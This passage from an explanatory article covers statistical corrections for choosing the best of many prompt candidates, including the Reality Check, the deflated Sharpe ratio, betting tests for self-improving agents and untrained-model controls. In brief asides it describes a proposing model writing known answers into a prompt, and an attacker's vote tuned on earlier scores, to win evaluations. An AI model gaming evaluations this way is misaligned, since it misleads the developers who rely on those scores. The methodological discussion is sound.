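A clear winner needs almost no correction, because it would have won even with average luck. In a near tie, winning is weak evidence of ability, and the correction becomes very large. The corrected estimate is too high as often as it is too low, but it moves by 8 points when the runner-up answers one more question correctly.

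Confidence intervals from this method can become extremely wide when the top candidates nearly tie. The alternative is a simultaneous margin, which covers all the candidates at once. For 20 prompts, it gives 79% plus or minus 14 points, however large the winner's lead. Andrews and colleagues combine the two methods in a hybrid interval that stays short for clear winners and is never much wider than the simultaneous margin.

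The method assumes a fixed list of candidates, so it suits the first round of a search or a set of finalists scored on new items.

### Corrections for backtests

Investors test trading strategies on historical prices, which is called backtesting. They all reuse the same history because they cannot collect a new sample of the past, so finance has developed corrections for choosing the best result of many tries.

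White's Reality Check (2000) tests whether the best strategy tried beat a benchmark by more than luck would explain. The analyst records every strategy's daily gain over the benchmark, then resamples the days many times. In each resample, the analyst recomputes each strategy's average gain and subtracts its original average, so that no strategy has a real advantage. The largest result in each resample is what the best strategy would achieve by luck alone. The best strategy passes if fewer than 5% of these maxima exceed its original average.

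A prompt developer can resample questions instead of days. Each resample uses the same questions for all candidates, so the method accounts for the candidates' similarity without estimating it explicitly. The best of 20 independent candidates has to beat the baseline by about 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for a single candidate fixed in advance. On 100 questions, with a baseline known to be 70%, 2.8 standard errors is about 13 points.

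Passing the test is evidence that the best score was not just luck on the old data, but the score may still not hold up on new data. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999) applied the test to nearly 8,000 trading rules and about a century of the Dow Jones index. The best rule up to 1986 passed, but it did not outperform in the ten years that followed.

Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio (2014) replaces the resampling with a formula. The Sharpe ratio of a strategy is its average return above a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. If *N* independent strategies have no skill and their Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of *d*, the best of them will have a ratio of about

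*d* × [0.42 Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/*N*) + 0.58 Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/(*eN*))]

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve and *e* is 2.718. The bracket is 1.90 for 20 tries, close to the 1.87 used for the best of 20 prompts. The method then calculates the probability that the strategy's true ratio exceeds this bar, allowing for the length of the record and for returns with rare large losses.

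In Bailey and López de Prado's example, a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over five years of daily returns, which would normally look excellent. After 100 tries with a *d* of 0.71, the bar is 1.79 and the probability of beating it is 90%. After 46 tries, that probability would be 95%.

Both methods need a record of every candidate tried, including those dropped early. Human analysts rarely keep one, but an automated search produces one as it runs. The number of candidates is still hard to interpret, because 200 light rewrites of one prompt amount to far fewer than 200 independent tries.

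Neither method covers candidates built from earlier scores. The coin-flip attacker's final vote scored about 60% on 10,000 questions, which is 20 standard errors above chance. A correction for the best of 1,001 independent tries requires only about 3.9 standard errors, so the vote would pass easily, although it is no better than chance on new questions.

### Testing by betting

The program must also decide whether to accept a candidate and when to stop collecting evidence about it. If it repeats an ordinary 5% test after every item and stops at the first significant result, it accepts far more than 5% of useless candidates. *Anytime-valid* tests keep the false-acceptance rate within the chosen limit however often the program checks the results.

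*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) uses such a test to decide whether a self-improving agent should keep a change to its prompt. The program runs the current prompt and the candidate on the same items and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining item, it makes an imaginary bet that the candidate is right. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half its wealth each time, so wealth grows by a factor of 1.5 after a win and halves after a loss. The program accepts the candidate if wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the items run out first.

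| Disagreement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which was right | new | new | old | new | new | new | new | new | new | new | new |
| Wealth | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 28.8 |

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair or unfavorable, and expected wealth never rises above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gambler who quit on reaching 20 would come out ahead on average from bets that aren't favorable. This keeps the error rate at or below 5% without a sample size fixed in advance.

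The drawback is that the test requires strong evidence. Eight wins in a row are enough, but a candidate with one loss needs ten wins. With half the wealth at stake on each disagreement, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of them. Suppose a candidate is truly 3 points better and disagrees with the incumbent on 16.8% of items, as in the earlier example. It wins 59% of the disagreements, so its wealth tends to shrink toward zero as items are added. Even with the best stake for this case, 18% of wealth, reaching 20 would take roughly 1,100 items.

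Shawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 40 items for selection and 120 separate items for checking. In one set of runs, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 57 points. Greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run, 30% to 42% of which brought no improvement on the separate items. The betting rule kept only the one large improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations.

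In the other set, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied from run to run. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, while the betting rule kept fewer than one. The greedy changes lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points but did not change the largest model's accuracy.

These tests favor a strict rule because the true gain was either huge or absent. When Shawn weakened the harmful instruction so that the possible gain was about 18 points, greedy acceptance captured all of it, while the betting rule captured 14 points. Most rewrites in a mature search differ by much less than 18 points, and in Hu and Tang's full runs, stricter rules did not beat greedy acceptance.

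Two common habits void the 5% guarantee, as Hu and Tang point out:

- **Testing the best of several candidates.** The guarantee covers one candidate fixed before the test. If four useless candidates run on the same items and the program tests the best, up to 20% of rounds can end in a false acceptance, because any of the four could have been the lucky one. Raising the required wealth from 20 to 80 restores the 5%, and a candidate then needs 11 straight wins.
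- **Reusing the items.** The bets are fair only on items that the candidate's design did not depend on. If the proposing model saw ten questions that the incumbent got wrong and wrote their answers into the prompt, the candidate could win ten bets in a row and reach a wealth of 58, even if it was no better on new questions. An incumbent that earlier rounds chose for its luck on these items tilts the bets the other way.

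Even on new items, the guarantee applies to each decision separately. A run that tests 20 useless candidates one after another can produce up to one false acceptance on average. Shawn tried a correction for the whole run, but at a strict error rate the correction missed the planted improvement completely. Shawn therefore claims no guarantee for the run and treats the effect of reusing items across rounds as a question to test by experiment.

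### Measuring what happens when nothing improves

Each of these calculations relies on a model of the noise. A developer can check the model by running the evaluation on an unchanged system, where any reported gain must be false.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, did this for language models that train on their own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B this way for three rounds and ran an untrained copy through the same evaluation. They studied a statistic that researchers use to show that training has taught a model something new. It counts the problems that the original model never solved in 128 attempts but the trained model solves at least once.

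The untrained copy "learned" 7 of 25 such problems (28%). This is the winner's curse in reverse, because choosing problems that the model failed every time also selects problems on which it was unlucky. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing all of the first 128 attempts and a 47% chance of at least one success in the next 128.

Because all seven successes were single lucky answers, requiring two successes reduced the false rate to zero in this comparison, but not in others. Xu and colleagues had trained several versions of the model and evaluated the untrained one at the start of each experiment, which gave them 11 independent evaluations and 110 ordered pairs to compare. Across these pairs, the stricter rule had a false rate of 5.8%, and 13.6% in the worst pair. A self-trained version had scored 4.8% by this rule, which looked like a small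 real gain only while the false rate seemed to be zero. The team found that even four evaluations of the untrained model could give a misleadingly low false rate, and that about nine were enough for a stable one.

The team then replaced the threshold with an exact test that compares each trained model's success count on a problem with a baseline of 1,408 attempts, pooled from the 11 evaluations of the untrained model, and corrects for testing many problems. They found no changes when they applied the test to each of the 11 untrained evaluations in turn. By the same test, training on answers from a stronger model improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely solved, while training on the original model's own answers improved results on zero to two.

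A control can also show that an effect is real. On 1,163 medium-difficulty problems, two kinds of self-training made the model lose 106 and 88 problems it had solved before. The untrained model lost a median of 8 over the same number of evaluations.

The untrained copy ran on the same problems, so it measures random variation in the model's answers but not in the team's draw of problems. The Reality Check's resampling provides a null distribution for the second kind of variation, because it simulates a different draw of problems.

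### Which error each remedy removes

| Remedy | Error it removes | What it needs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested cross-validation | All selection bias, including adaptive overfitting | Several complete searches | No score for the particular prompt deployed |
| Repeated splits of an unused pool | Luck in choosing among finalists | Items the search never used | A gap between the weighted rule and the top finalist |
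| Shrinkage toward the group mean | Luck in picking the best of a round | Results for each item | The incumbent's luck, unless a pilot run corrects it |
| Inference on winners, Reality Check, deflated Sharpe ratio | Luck in picking the best of a fixed list | Scores of the candidates tried | Adaptation to earlier scores |
| Betting test | False acceptances from repeated looks at the results | One candidate at a time, on new items | Errors that add up over many candidates |
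| Unchanged system as a control | Random variation in answers, and flaws in the statistic | About nine repeated evaluations | Luck in which items the developer drew |
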